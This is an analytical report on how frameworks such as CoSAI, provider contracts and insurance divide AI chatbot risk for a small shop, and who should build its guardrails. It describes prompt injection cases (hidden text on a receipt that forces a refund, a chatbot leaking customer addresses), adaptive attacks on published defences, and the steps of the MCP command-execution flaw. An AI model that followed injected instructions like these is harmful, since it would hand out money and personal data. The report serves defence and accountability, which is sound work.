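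## How do published frameworks, contracts and insurance divide the burden today?

The furniture shop's owner has to work out the rules from voluntary frameworks, click-through contracts and insurance policies, because there is no equivalent of the card companies' security standard for chatbots. The frameworks suggest who should do each task, while the contracts and policies largely determine who pays if it isn't done.

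### Five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose participants include Anthropic, Cisco, IBM and Meta. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which CoSAI's board approved in May, divides an AI system into five layers and recommends that each component within them have "exactly one accountable party", which answers for the result even if another company does the work. Anton Chuvakin, who had earlier argued for "shared fate" at Google Cloud, contributed to the framework.

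| Layer | What it covers | Who is mainly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Rules for using the system, staff training, legal compliance | The business |
| Information | Which data the system may use and keep | The business, the model provider |
| Application | The product around the model, its tools and safety checks | The application developer, the agent software's supplier |
| Platform | The servers and services that run the model | The platform provider, the model provider |
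| Model | Training, testing, publishing known weaknesses | The model provider |

Some layers have two accountable parties because they contain several components. If the shop buys a finished chatbot, the vendor is the application developer.

The customer takes on more responsibility as it runs more of the system itself. With a finished product, CoSAI has the customer share the duties in the first four layers and gives it none for the model. On rented servers, the customer owns all five layers. The summary table confusingly lists the provider as managing all five too, but the detailed lists are clearer and make the provider responsible mainly for the machines, storage and network.

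CoSAI creates a more serious problem for a small business by calling it "responsible" for filtering content and for the application's safety systems, while the model provider or application developer is "accountable". In charts of this kind, the responsible party normally does the work, so the business would have to work on filters it cannot access because they are inside the vendor's product.

### When the agent acts without supervision

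CoSAI also adjusts the division of responsibility according to how independently an agent works, on a scale from L0 (it only provides information) to L5 (it makes decisions across several areas and people review them afterwards). At L0 and L1, the business keeps primary accountability because a person starts or approves every operation. That makes sense when the person is an employee using an AI tool, but less sense for a public chatbot, where a stranger starts the conversation.

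The shop's refund chatbot is L4 because nobody is watching it on a Sunday night and people deal only with exceptions. It would be L3 if somebody actively watched it. At L4, the application developer and the supplier of the agent software share accountability for what the chatbot does, and this sharing fits poorly with the rule of one accountable party. The shop stays accountable for setting the limits, deciding when a person must step in, and making sure that someone can. This division is close to the one that the tests of control, information, cost and capacity would produce.

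The tests and records that CoSAI expects at L4 are much harder for a small firm. They include:

- a test of the off switch every month or after each new deployment;
- regular reviews of the agent's permissions;
- full logs of its actions;
- tests of five levels of human intervention, from a mild correction to an emergency shutdown.

In CoSAI's example, an "incident commander" halts the agent within seconds of a safety violation. At the shop, the owner would have that role, but the owner is asleep and could not act that quickly.

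The monthly switch test is manageable, however. The owner can turn off the refund action, ask the chatbot for a refund, check that the request fails and turn the action back on. At ten minutes a test, this takes two hours a year. CoSAI lists override test results as evidence from the application developer's layer, so the vendor of a finished chatbot could do most of the remaining testing once for all its customers.

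### A leaked address at the furniture shop

CoSAI's example is a prompt injection that gets past a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. At the furniture shop, a visitor might type instructions that make the chatbot list other customers' names and addresses. The table applies CoSAI's division of responsibility to the three ways of getting a chatbot.

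| Duty | Finished chatbot | Built on an API | Open-weight model, self-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the model's weakness to injection and publish what remains | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider, until the shop changes the model |
| Keep each customer's systems separate | Platform provider | Platform provider | Server host, or the shop on its own machines |
| Build guardrails, check input, restrict access to data | Vendor | Shop | Shop |
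| Decide which data is sensitive and what the chatbot may read | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Have an incident procedure | Shop | Shop | Shop |

A shop that uses a finished chatbot has two of the five duties. Deciding that addresses are sensitive takes a minute. Deciding what the chatbot may read is also easy in principle, but some products don't offer that choice. Gorgias's chatbot, for example, uses the support staff's existing connection, so the shop is accountable for a decision the vendor has already made.

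An incident procedure can be a single page with the vendor's phone number and instructions for switching the chatbot off. That page would not help the owner work out whose addresses the visitor saw, because the vendor has most of the logs.

If the shop uses the API, it also has to build the protections that, in CoSAI's words, "should have prevented the chatbot from reaching" the data. CoSAI's division is reasonable for a company with programmers, but here it gives the most important duty to a business that can't perform it.

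CoSAI's separate list of who owns each kind of text in a prompt assigns the documents that the software retrieves to the application developer, and the user's input to the customer. When a shop buys a finished product, this oddly makes the vendor the owner of the returns policy that the shop wrote, and apparently makes the shop the owner of an attack that a stranger typed. A better rule would make the shop accountable for whether its returns policy is correct, and the vendor for what its software does with hostile text.

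### A committee of six in a firm of twelve

CoSAI provides a playbook for applying the framework. In the first 30 days, an organisation lists its AI systems and vendors, reviews past incidents and contracts, and negotiates responsibilities with suppliers. Over the next 90 days, it sets up a governance committee, updates its vendor contracts, and writes and rehearses incident plans. It then holds regular reviews through the year.

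The committee has an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. If a different person filled each role, the committee would include half of the furniture shop's employees. A one-hour meeting each month would then take 72 hours of staff time a year, compared with the estimated 97 hours for all the shop's first-year AI and security work. More likely, the owner would hold all six roles and there would be no meetings.

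This test is unfair in one respect because CoSAI offers the committee as a template and clearly had larger organisations in mind. A small firm could keep only the central idea, which is to "put a name next to every component", as CoSAI (2026) advises in a summary of the framework. A shop with one chatbot could do this on one page in about an hour if its vendor supplied the names of the model and platform providers.

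Negotiating with suppliers is a different matter, because a shop with so little bargaining power can only accept the standard contract or go elsewhere.

CoSAI also covers false promises only in part. Its framework and summary both use the Air Canada case as a warning, along with a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevy Tahoe for $1. However, CoSAI's stated focus is security, and it excludes hallucinations (answers an AI system invents). The framework can identify who should set limits on a chatbot's promises, but it gives little help with making the answers accurate.

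### Microsoft's layers and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls

Microsoft's framework, which has platform, application and usage layers, generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. Under it, a provider may also let the customer configure some controls. The framework is easier to understand than CoSAI's but includes little about the separate company that trained the model. CoSAI's framework covers that company, as well as training data and industry regulation.

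The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, goes into far more detail. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) explains how businesses that use AI should carry out each one. If the shop's owner spent 15 minutes on each control, all 247 would take about 62 hours.

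The Cloud Security Alliance says providers should arrange independent assessments at least once a year, while customers need only read the provider's audit report, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise any concerns. But it also asks customers to evaluate the whole AI supply chain, including their providers' suppliers, and to verify that providers have fixed critical findings. The owner can request an audit report but would struggle to tell whether a gap in it puts the shop's orders at risk.

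These controls would be more useful to the shop if its vendor went through all 247 once and published the result.

None of this settles who pays, and CoSAI states that its framework leaves the consequences of failures to law, contracts and company policy. It advises organisations to make sure their contracts cover "consequence and remedy". For a shop that has lost money, the standard contract therefore matters more than any of the diagrams.

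### What the model providers' contracts require

A shop that builds on a model provider's API accepts the provider's terms directly. If it buys a finished chatbot instead, it accepts the vendor's terms, and the vendor accepts the provider's. Three parts of these contracts matter most here. A warranty is a promise about the quality of the service. A liability cap is the most one side can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues it.

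Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have applied since 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), but the entries below for OpenAI's customer duties and indemnity come from the May 2025 agreement and from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. The liability cap did not change in the 2026 agreement, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. For Google, the table covers its cloud service and draws partly on Google Cloud (2026), an April list of the AI services that Google's indemnity covers, which Google has since replaced.

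| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer must | Judge whether outputs suit the use; tell users to check facts; answer for all account activity | Judge whether outputs are accurate and suitable; answer for everyone using its application; leave safety measures in place | Keep to Google's restrictions on use, which now also cover AI agents |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the past 12 months | Fees paid in the past 12 months | Fees paid in the past 12 months; $5,000 for free services |
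| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims involving listed services |
| Main gaps in the indemnity | Changed outputs, customer's own data, combinations with others' technology | The same, plus safety features the customer did not use | Models not yet generally available |

Anthropic and OpenAI promise little about how their services will perform. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and does not promise accurate outputs. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised that the service would match its documentation in all important respects, but otherwise supplied it "as is". Neither company promises that a model will resist prompt injection, since nobody can guarantee that, so a successful attack doesn't in itself show that the provider broke the contract.

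Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users that factual statements may be false and need independent checking. A shop could meet this requirement with a notice under the chat window advising people to confirm any delivery dates the chatbot gives them, but the notice wouldn't necessarily protect the shop against claims by its own customers.

The indemnities cover few of the shop's problems. They apply to intellectual property claims, such as an artist's or publisher's claim that the chatbot copied their work, but not to a leaked address, an improper refund or an invented discount. A small deployer could lose even this protection without noticing. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for outputs if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant safety feature, and an owner who relied on a coding agent may never have heard of the feature.

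Such terms can change quickly. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its restrictions on use to AI agents and added breaches involving agents to its indemnification clause, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. A shop could also easily miss a restriction in Google's separate terms for developers. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibits customers from using the API in a website that is "likely to be accessed by" people under 18. A furniture shop that sells desks and bunk beds might well have such visitors.

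### Promises that run the other way

Customers also have to indemnify the model provider. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers must cover claims related to their applications or content. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they provide or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. Both companies exempt indemnities from the liability cap. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exemption from OpenAI's current agreement.

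Suppose the furniture shop has built its own chatbot on OpenAI's API, and a customer whose address leaked sues both companies. Under the agreement, the shop might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs as well as its own, without limit. If the shop instead blamed OpenAI for the leak, it could usually recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI. The clauses give each side a cap and an indemnity, but the shop is much more likely to need the protection they leave out. Anthropic's narrower wording might lead to the same result, since the shop provided the leaked data.

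OpenAI's May 2025 agreement generally rules out claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but makes an exception if OpenAI breaks its own security commitments. The liability cap has no such exception. So if OpenAI broke those commitments, a shop could claim lost profits but would recover no more than a year's fees, unless it could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

OpenAI's November 2026 terms cover Dots, its personal agents that can send email and make purchases, and related features. Customers are responsible for the agents' actions, for setting appropriate limits and for reviewing what the agents do. They must also monitor their accounts and report payment errors. An owner who let such an agent reorder stock would have to check its orders, and would bear the cost if it ordered 200 tables instead of 20.

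Even terms for supplying a product list can favor the AI provider. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* caps OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 and requires shops that send it product feeds to indemnify the company.

Providers can also switch the service off. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it sees a risk to its systems or a breach of its rules, or if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs. Suspension is useful for stopping an attack, but Anthropic accepts no liability for the resulting losses, so a shop that lost its chatbot during its January sale would receive no compensation.

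### A $60,000 loss and a $1,200 cap

In an invented case, a shop has paid $1,200 for its chatbot over the past year. An attacker tricks the chatbot, and the shop loses $60,000: $12,000 in improper refunds, $18,000 for investigating a data leak and informing customers, and $30,000 in lost sales.

If the contract has a typical cap of a year's fees, the shop can recover at most $1,200, or 2% of its $60,000 loss. It bears the other $58,800 even if the supplier was entirely at fault. To recover anything, it has to prove that the supplier broke the contract, and it may have to do so in arbitration. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, disputes with British and European customers go to an arbitrator in Dublin and most others to one in San Francisco. A lawyer charging $300 an hour would use up the $1,200 in four hours.

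Under Google's liability cap, a customer that paid Google Cloud $1,200 could recover up to $1,200, while one that used a free service could in theory recover up to $5,000.

There is a good argument for caps. If each shop had a 2% chance of such a loss in a year, the expected loss would be $1,200, and a vendor that covered it in full would have to double its price. Many shops would rather pay less and take the risk. Without a cap, one bad year could also bankrupt a small vendor, and its customers would then lose the chatbot and go uncompensated.

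The argument against caps is that they give the supplier less reason to prevent the loss. The effect is strongest at the top of the chain. Suppose the vendor has 2,000 customers like this one and pays a model provider $480,000 a year, and a flaw in the model costs each shop $60,000, or $120 million in total. If both contracts cap liability at a year's fees, the shops can recover $2.4 million from the vendor, and the vendor can recover $480,000 from the model provider. The model provider is the only company that can correct the model, yet it pays 0.4% of the damage. It would still lose customers and reputation, which may matter more to it than the $480,000.

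### The vendor in the middle

For a shop that uses a finished chatbot, the relevant contract is the one with the chatbot's vendor. An article from the professional association ISACA compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the vendor that builds on the model to a dealer or rental firm, and the customer to a driver. The vendor has to follow the model provider's terms and pass the relevant obligations on to its customers in plain language. It should also offer filtering, monitoring and settings that help customers use the system responsibly.

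The comparison helps explain how obligations pass down the supply chain, but it suggests that AI suppliers take on more responsibility than they do. Drivers are responsible for speeding, but they don't have to test the brakes before each journey, and a carmaker can't avoid every claim about faulty brakes by selling the car "as is". Intercom, by contrast, leaves customers to test its Fin chatbot.

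ConductAtlas found clauses limiting liability on 281 of the 343 online platforms it tracks, so an owner should expect one in a chatbot vendor's contract too. Although a shop can't negotiate these contracts, it can compare vendors before buying. For example, they differ on whether a data breach has a higher liability cap, how quickly the vendor must report a breach, and whether the customer can get its logs afterwards. Consumer and data protection law may override parts of any of these contracts.

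### What insurance might cover

Insurance could pay for some of the losses that the contracts leave with the shop. Small firms often have a general liability policy, which covers injuries, damaged property and certain claims such as defamation, but most of the chatbot's likely failures involve other kinds of loss.

| Failure | Insurance most likely to help | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False promise to a customer | Professional liability | Many shops don't have it |
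| Leaked order data | Cyber | The insurer may require MFA and other precautions |
| Refund obtained by a trick | Crime, or a fraud extension to cyber cover | The shop paid the money itself, and limits are often low |
| Breach at a supplier | Cyber | Some policies cover only the shop's own systems |

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion that would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI in several kinds of liability policy. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission for AI exclusions, although AIG said at the time that it had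 no plans to use them.

A wide exclusion could leave a small firm without coverage even if AI played only a minor part in the loss. If a chatbot gives the wrong weight limit for a shelf and the shelf falls on someone, general liability insurance would normally cover the injury. With an AI exclusion, the insurer could refuse the claim. Insurers can choose whether to include these exclusions, so the owner has to check the policy for one, especially at renewal.

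Insurers have reason to be cautious. They can usually pay for one shop's fire because the other shops they insure don't burn down on the same day. A flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders at once, and insurers have few past claims to help them estimate how likely that is.

Other insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system first, which is practical for a vendor's product but probably too expensive for one shop's chatbot.

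The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, links its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. A vendor's certificate could give a shop owner a simple but incomplete sign of quality. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared the standard with its own 247 controls and found that AIUC-1 fully matched 70, partly matched 73 and left out 104. It considers 97 of those 104 to be intentional omissions that more general security standards cover. An owner should therefore also look for a general security certificate.

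Ordinary cyber insurance is more realistic for a furniture shop, but the owner has to complete the application accurately. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly stated in its application that it used MFA to protect its systems. Both sides then agreed to cancel the policy. Many small firms use MFA on only some accounts, so an owner could easily tick "yes" in good faith and learn of the mistake only after making a claim.

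In the $60,000 example, a cyber policy might pay the $18,000 for dealing with the data leak, less an excess of perhaps $2,500. It might not pay for the refunds, because the shop's own software sent the money. Cover for lost sales often applies only when systems stop working, but here the shop lost sales because customers no longer trusted it. With $15,500 from the insurer and the full $1,200 from the supplier, the shop would still be $43,300 short.

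## Who should build and maintain the guardrails?

In the $60,000 example, contracts and insurance covered just over a quarter of the furniture shop's loss. Guardrails that prevent or limit such a loss would help the shop far more. The table shows who can build and test the five main kinds of guardrail if the shop uses a finished chatbot.

| Guardrail | Who can build it | Who can test it | What it can't stop |
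|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Model provider | Model provider, outside researchers, vendor | New tricks; lies about a damaged table |
| Input and output filters | Model provider, platform provider, vendor | Vendor, on the whole product | Attacks that look like ordinary requests |
| Written instructions | Vendor, with the shop's policies | Vendor; shop for its own policies | A visitor who talks the model out of them |
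| Limits on data and tools | Vendor | Vendor; shop can try a $101 refund | Misuse within the limits |
| Human approval | Vendor builds the pause, shop supplies the person | Shop | Lies that also convince the person |

If the shop builds its own chatbot on an API, it takes the vendor's place in every row.

### Model training and prompt injection

How well a model resists tricks depends mainly on the provider that trained it. A vendor or shop can test the finished chatbot by trying to trick it, but an afternoon of failed attempts is weak evidence that it is secure, because attackers have more time and share methods that work. Customising a model can weaken its safety training, so a vendor that does this should test the model again afterwards.

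Even very good training does not fully prevent prompt injection. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user persuades the model to break its rules, from indirect ones, in which the model reads instructions hidden in content such as an email. At the furniture shop, a customer could upload a receipt with a line of white text telling the chatbot to approve a full refund.

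The difficulty is that a model receives the vendor's instructions, the returns policy, the customer's message and the uploaded receipt as one sequence of text. The vendor's software can label each part, and training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in some parts, but nothing inside the model enforces the labels. Whether the model follows a sentence therefore depends on its wording and context, and an attacker can keep changing the wording.

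Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent separation and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. A model that ignored every instruction from outsiders would also ignore a customer who asks it to cancel an order.

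Microsoft offers a partial remedy called Spotlighting. It rewrites a document in base-64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, so that the model can more easily tell the document apart from its instructions. But the model still has to read the document. According to Microsoft, the method makes documents longer and so more expensive to process, and it is off by default.

Replit's AI agent builds apps for people who may not know how to program. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Replit does not guarantee protection against prompt injection. It asks customers to keep untrusted outside content away from the agent unless they have cleaned it first. A business that runs a public chatbot can't follow that advice, because every visitor's message is untrusted outside content.

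### How often attacks still succeed

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A good score against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

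Model providers have quickly become better at blocking attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic tested an agent that works in a web browser and found that 23.6% of attacks succeeded without its safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards.

The rate rises sharply with the number of attempts an attacker gets. On a different test, from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 worked about 5% of the time. Attackers with ten attempts succeeded in about a third of cases, and those with 100 attempts in 63%.

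How well a model resists attacks depends partly on what surrounds it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers with 200 attempts got through 57% of the time despite the safeguards. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and probably resist better. But a vendor still has to test its own refund chatbot, because a model provider's figure for a different product may not apply to it.

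### Which filters are on by default?

A filter is usually a separate model that checks text entering or leaving the main model. The large platforms differ widely in which filters they turn on for new customers.

| Service | On by default | Customer must switch on | Customer can turn off | Documentation from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Protection against core harms | Harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content, jailbreaks | Everything except core protection | October 2026 |
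| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI models | Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm; direct attacks; copied text and code | Indirect attacks, Spotlighting, personal information, unsupported answers | Direct-attack and copying checks freely; harm filters only with approval | December 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | None | All, several for a fee | All | Undated |

Google's *Safety settings* explains that its adjustable filters are off for Gemini 2.5 and later because the models are already safe enough for most uses. That argument is reasonable for hate speech, where an extra filter would mostly annoy a furniture shop's customers, but less convincing for the jailbreak filter, given how often persistent attackers succeed. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* says customers can't turn off the protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons,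 but it doesn't list improper refunds among those harms.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives the same default, but Google Cloud normally considers both how likely content is to be unsafe and how severe it is, while the Gemini API considers only the likelihood. A vendor that moved from one service to the other could therefore get different results from similar settings.

Microsoft does more by default, according to its *Configure content filters*. A customer needs approval to turn the harm filters off, and Microsoft was not accepting new customers into the group that could apply. So a provider can refuse to offer an unsafe setting. But the filter for indirect attacks, which might catch the white text on the receipt, is off by default. Microsoft couldn't just switch it on for everyone, because it works only if the builder's software marks which text comes from documents.

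According to Microsoft's documentation from June 2026, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces that of the underlying model. A builder who leaves a protection out of the agent's guardrail therefore loses it, even if the model's guardrail included it. Microsoft can also check what an agent sends to its tools and what the tools return, but this feature was still in preview at the time.

The same documentation reverses the filter's scale for harmful content. It describes "High" as the most restrictive level, but at that level the filter flags only the most severe material. Even an owner who read the instructions carefully could choose "High" to be safe and get the weakest filtering short of none.

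Amazon leaves the most to the customer. To use the prompt attack filter, a builder has to select it, choose a level from "None" to "High" and decide whether it should block attacks or only detect them, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists content filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. If the furniture shop had 30 conversations a day of ten units each, it would pay about €2.30 a month. If the shop left the filter off, it would more likely be because nobody knew about it than because of the price.

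Amazon handles maintenance well. AWS updates the models behind its filters to deal with new attacks, and customers don't have to do anything to get the updates. AWS still recommends that customers keep testing, since an update could change what a filter blocks.

The best division is for the platform provider to build and update the filters and for the vendor to configure and test them. The vendor can do the testing for all its customers, which a shop can't sensibly do for itself. Protection against prompt attacks should be on from the start because customers tend to keep the default.

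### Why a second filter may add little

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach the shop's chatbot. The first filter misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. A second filter, which misses 20% of attacks when tested alone, then checks those 100.

If the filters fail independently, the second one misses 20 of the 100, and 2% of the original attacks get past both. But if the 100 are difficult attacks that most filters miss, the second filter might let through 80 of them, and 8% of the original attacks would get past both.

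A vendor couldn't use the suppliers' own figures to tell these cases apart, because the second filter misses 200 of the 1,000 attacks in both. Filters that learned from similar examples will probably miss similar attacks, so the share of attacks that get past both is likely to be above 2%. The vendor would have to test the filters together to measure it.

A persistent attacker will probably succeed whether each attempt has a 2% or an 8% chance of working. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one. A daily refund cap of $300 doesn't change those odds, but it limits the loss to $300 a day in both cases.

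### Instructions, limits and approval

The vendor writes most of the chatbot's instructions, and the shop adds its policies. Instructions work well for setting tone and handling ordinary questions, and the owner can test them with twenty real customer questions. But they won't reliably stop an attacker, who may get around a refund limit that is written only in the instructions.

Limits on data and tools are more reliable. Besides the refund caps, a vendor could write code that:

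- shows the chatbot only the orders of a customer who has logged in;
- sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order;
- refuses a refund on an order that the shop delivered more than 30 days ago.

With these limits, whoever wrote the white text on the receipt could still get an undeserved refund, but not a neighbour's address or a refund for someone else's sofa. CoSAI gives the supplier of the agent software primary responsibility for controls on tool use, and the application developer a supporting role. This makes sense for features every agent needs, such as a way to set a cap, but only the application developer knows that a refund should go back to the original card.

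Human approval is practical when risky actions are rare. If the furniture shop processes five refunds a week and each takes two minutes to check, the owner spends ten minutes a week on them.

Approvals also become less reliable with repetition, as people start clicking "yes" without reading. Replit asks its customers to treat each approval as a real review, but a supplier can also improve the approval screen. If the screen shows only the chatbot's summary ("customer reports broken leg, refund due"), an attacker who has fooled the chatbot may fool the owner too. The screen should show the order, the photo and the customer's earlier refunds, taken directly from the shop's records.

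### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Vendors and researchers often disagree about who is responsible for a weakness. The security company behind Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* reported flaws in several AI tools and says vendors almost always replied that issues such as prompt injection were "out of scope". The company has an interest in making the problem look large, but two well-documented disputes followed a similar course.

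One concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to data and tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported that attackers could use MCP's official software to take over servers. The attack works like this:

1. An application starts an MCP connector on its own machine by running a command from its settings.
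2. MCP's software runs whatever command it finds there.
3. An outsider gets a different command into those settings, for example through a web form or a prompt injection.
4. The machine runs the outsider's command, even if the connector then fails to start and the application shows an error.

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers first noticed this in a tool called GPT Researcher. They suspected LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, but traced the cause to Anthropic's original code.

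OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the team ran commands on six live services belonging to real companies and got a harmless test version of a malicious connector into nine of 11 MCP directories. Its figure of 200,000 vulnerable installations is an upper estimate, and the team counted about 7,000 servers that anyone on the internet could reach. OX sells a product that detects the problem, so it has a reason to stress the scale, but the commands it ran on live services are strong evidence that the danger was real.

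Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". In a statement to OX quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. Anthropic then revised its security guidance to advise caution with connectors of this kind. The widely repeated claim that Anthropic made developers responsible for checking commands comes from OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic had issued no public statement and did not answer a request for comment.

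Anthropic's argument about approval fits a programmer who approves a new command on their own computer, because that programmer has made a choice. It fits less well in GPT Researcher, where the command could come from whoever was using the web page. It also fits less well in Windsurf, a coding tool, where a malicious website could get the AI to change the settings and run the command without any click from the programmer.

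A better argument for leaving the protocol alone is that running a command is how a local connector starts, and an open standard has to work for many purposes. LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour intended, according to bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Secure use is also possible, as GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*.

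OX replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover and fix the same weakness. Its list of affected products supports this, since only three of the ten had a patch. OX proposed that MCP's software should run only approved commands, or require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before it runs others. Approving commands would not be a complete solution, because Upsonic, one of the ten products, already did this and the researchers got round it by adding extra text to a permitted command.

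The "dangerous mode" is the better proposal, because developers who need the flexibility could keep it while everyone else had a safer default. It would probably break some existing software, so the maintainers would have to give developers time to adapt. The project's current rules leave the job to developers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the local connection "is not a sandbox", so it does not confine what a connector can do, and makes whoever deploys a connector with reduced permissions responsible for isolating it. Yet CoSAI, in which Anthropic participates, lists sandboxing among the duties of companies that supply agent frameworks. Whether MCP's software is such a framework is debatable, but its maintainers are clearly better placed to act than the furniture shop's owner, who may be a developer only in the sense of having described a chatbot to a coding agent,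 and who has never heard of MCP.

### The Lovable exposures

Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people create websites and apps by describing them. In 2025, apps that stored data in Supabase, a separate database service, often sent requests to the database directly from the visitor's browser. This setup is safe only if the database has row-level security, a set of rules about which records each visitor may see. Without those rules, a visitor could change "show my record" to "show all records" and get every user's data.

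On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that a Lovable-built site exposed about 500 users' email addresses. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase and found inadequate access rules in 170 of them, about 10% (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). Some of these projects exposed payment details or secret keys for other services. The scan covered only home pages, so the true share may have been higher.

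Palmer says that Lovable at first denied there was a problem, and that it acknowledged his email on 24 March but never answered it. Palmer's employer stood to gain from the story, but on 14 April an engineer who worked for neither company independently found home addresses and personal debts in Lovable apps within 47 minutes. Ten days later, Lovable introduced a security scan, but it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. In May, Palmer added a record marked "paid" to the original site's database without paying.

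Lovable's statements about security were inconsistent. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the company told users their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while suggesting that a person review any app with sensitive data. When the findings became public in May, Lovable admitted its security was not yet where it wanted it to be. But NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records that Lovable disputes the flaw, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

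That position would be fair if customers could secure their own apps. Lovable's customers came to it because they couldn't program, and most had probably never heard of row-level security. Lovable generated the code and could check every app before publication.

It has since moved a long way in that direction. Lovable (2026) announced on 1 June that it would automatically scan every app before publication, which takes 10 to 15 seconds. A deeper check that reads all the app's code takes two to four minutes. By early December 2026, according to Lovable's documentation, the quick check looked for rules that let everyone in as well as for missing rules. Some gaps remain:

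- a customer with unresolved critical problems can usually choose to publish anyway;
- only new workspaces on the Enterprise plan block this from the start;
- the deeper check generally runs only if someone starts it, and only Enterprise customers can schedule it;
- the customer is still responsible for the app's security.

Large companies thus get the safest default, even though they are the most likely to have somebody who understands the warning. It would be better to block publication for everyone when the scan finds a critical problem, and let customers override the block after reading a plain description such as "anyone can download your customers' addresses". False alarms would annoy some customers, but a delayed launch usually does less harm than a leak.

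In April 2026, The Stack reported another exposure at Lovable, in which strangers could read people's chats with the AI on projects marked "public". Lovable said that many users had thought "public" referred only to the finished app. It had made new projects private by December 2025, then accidentally reopened access to the chats in February. The researcher who reported the problem said that Lovable's fix protected new projects but not existing ones.

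The problem affected more than one company. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files in May 2026 that were made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. One belonged to a British cabinet supplier and showed its full customer-service conversations. Researchers said some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

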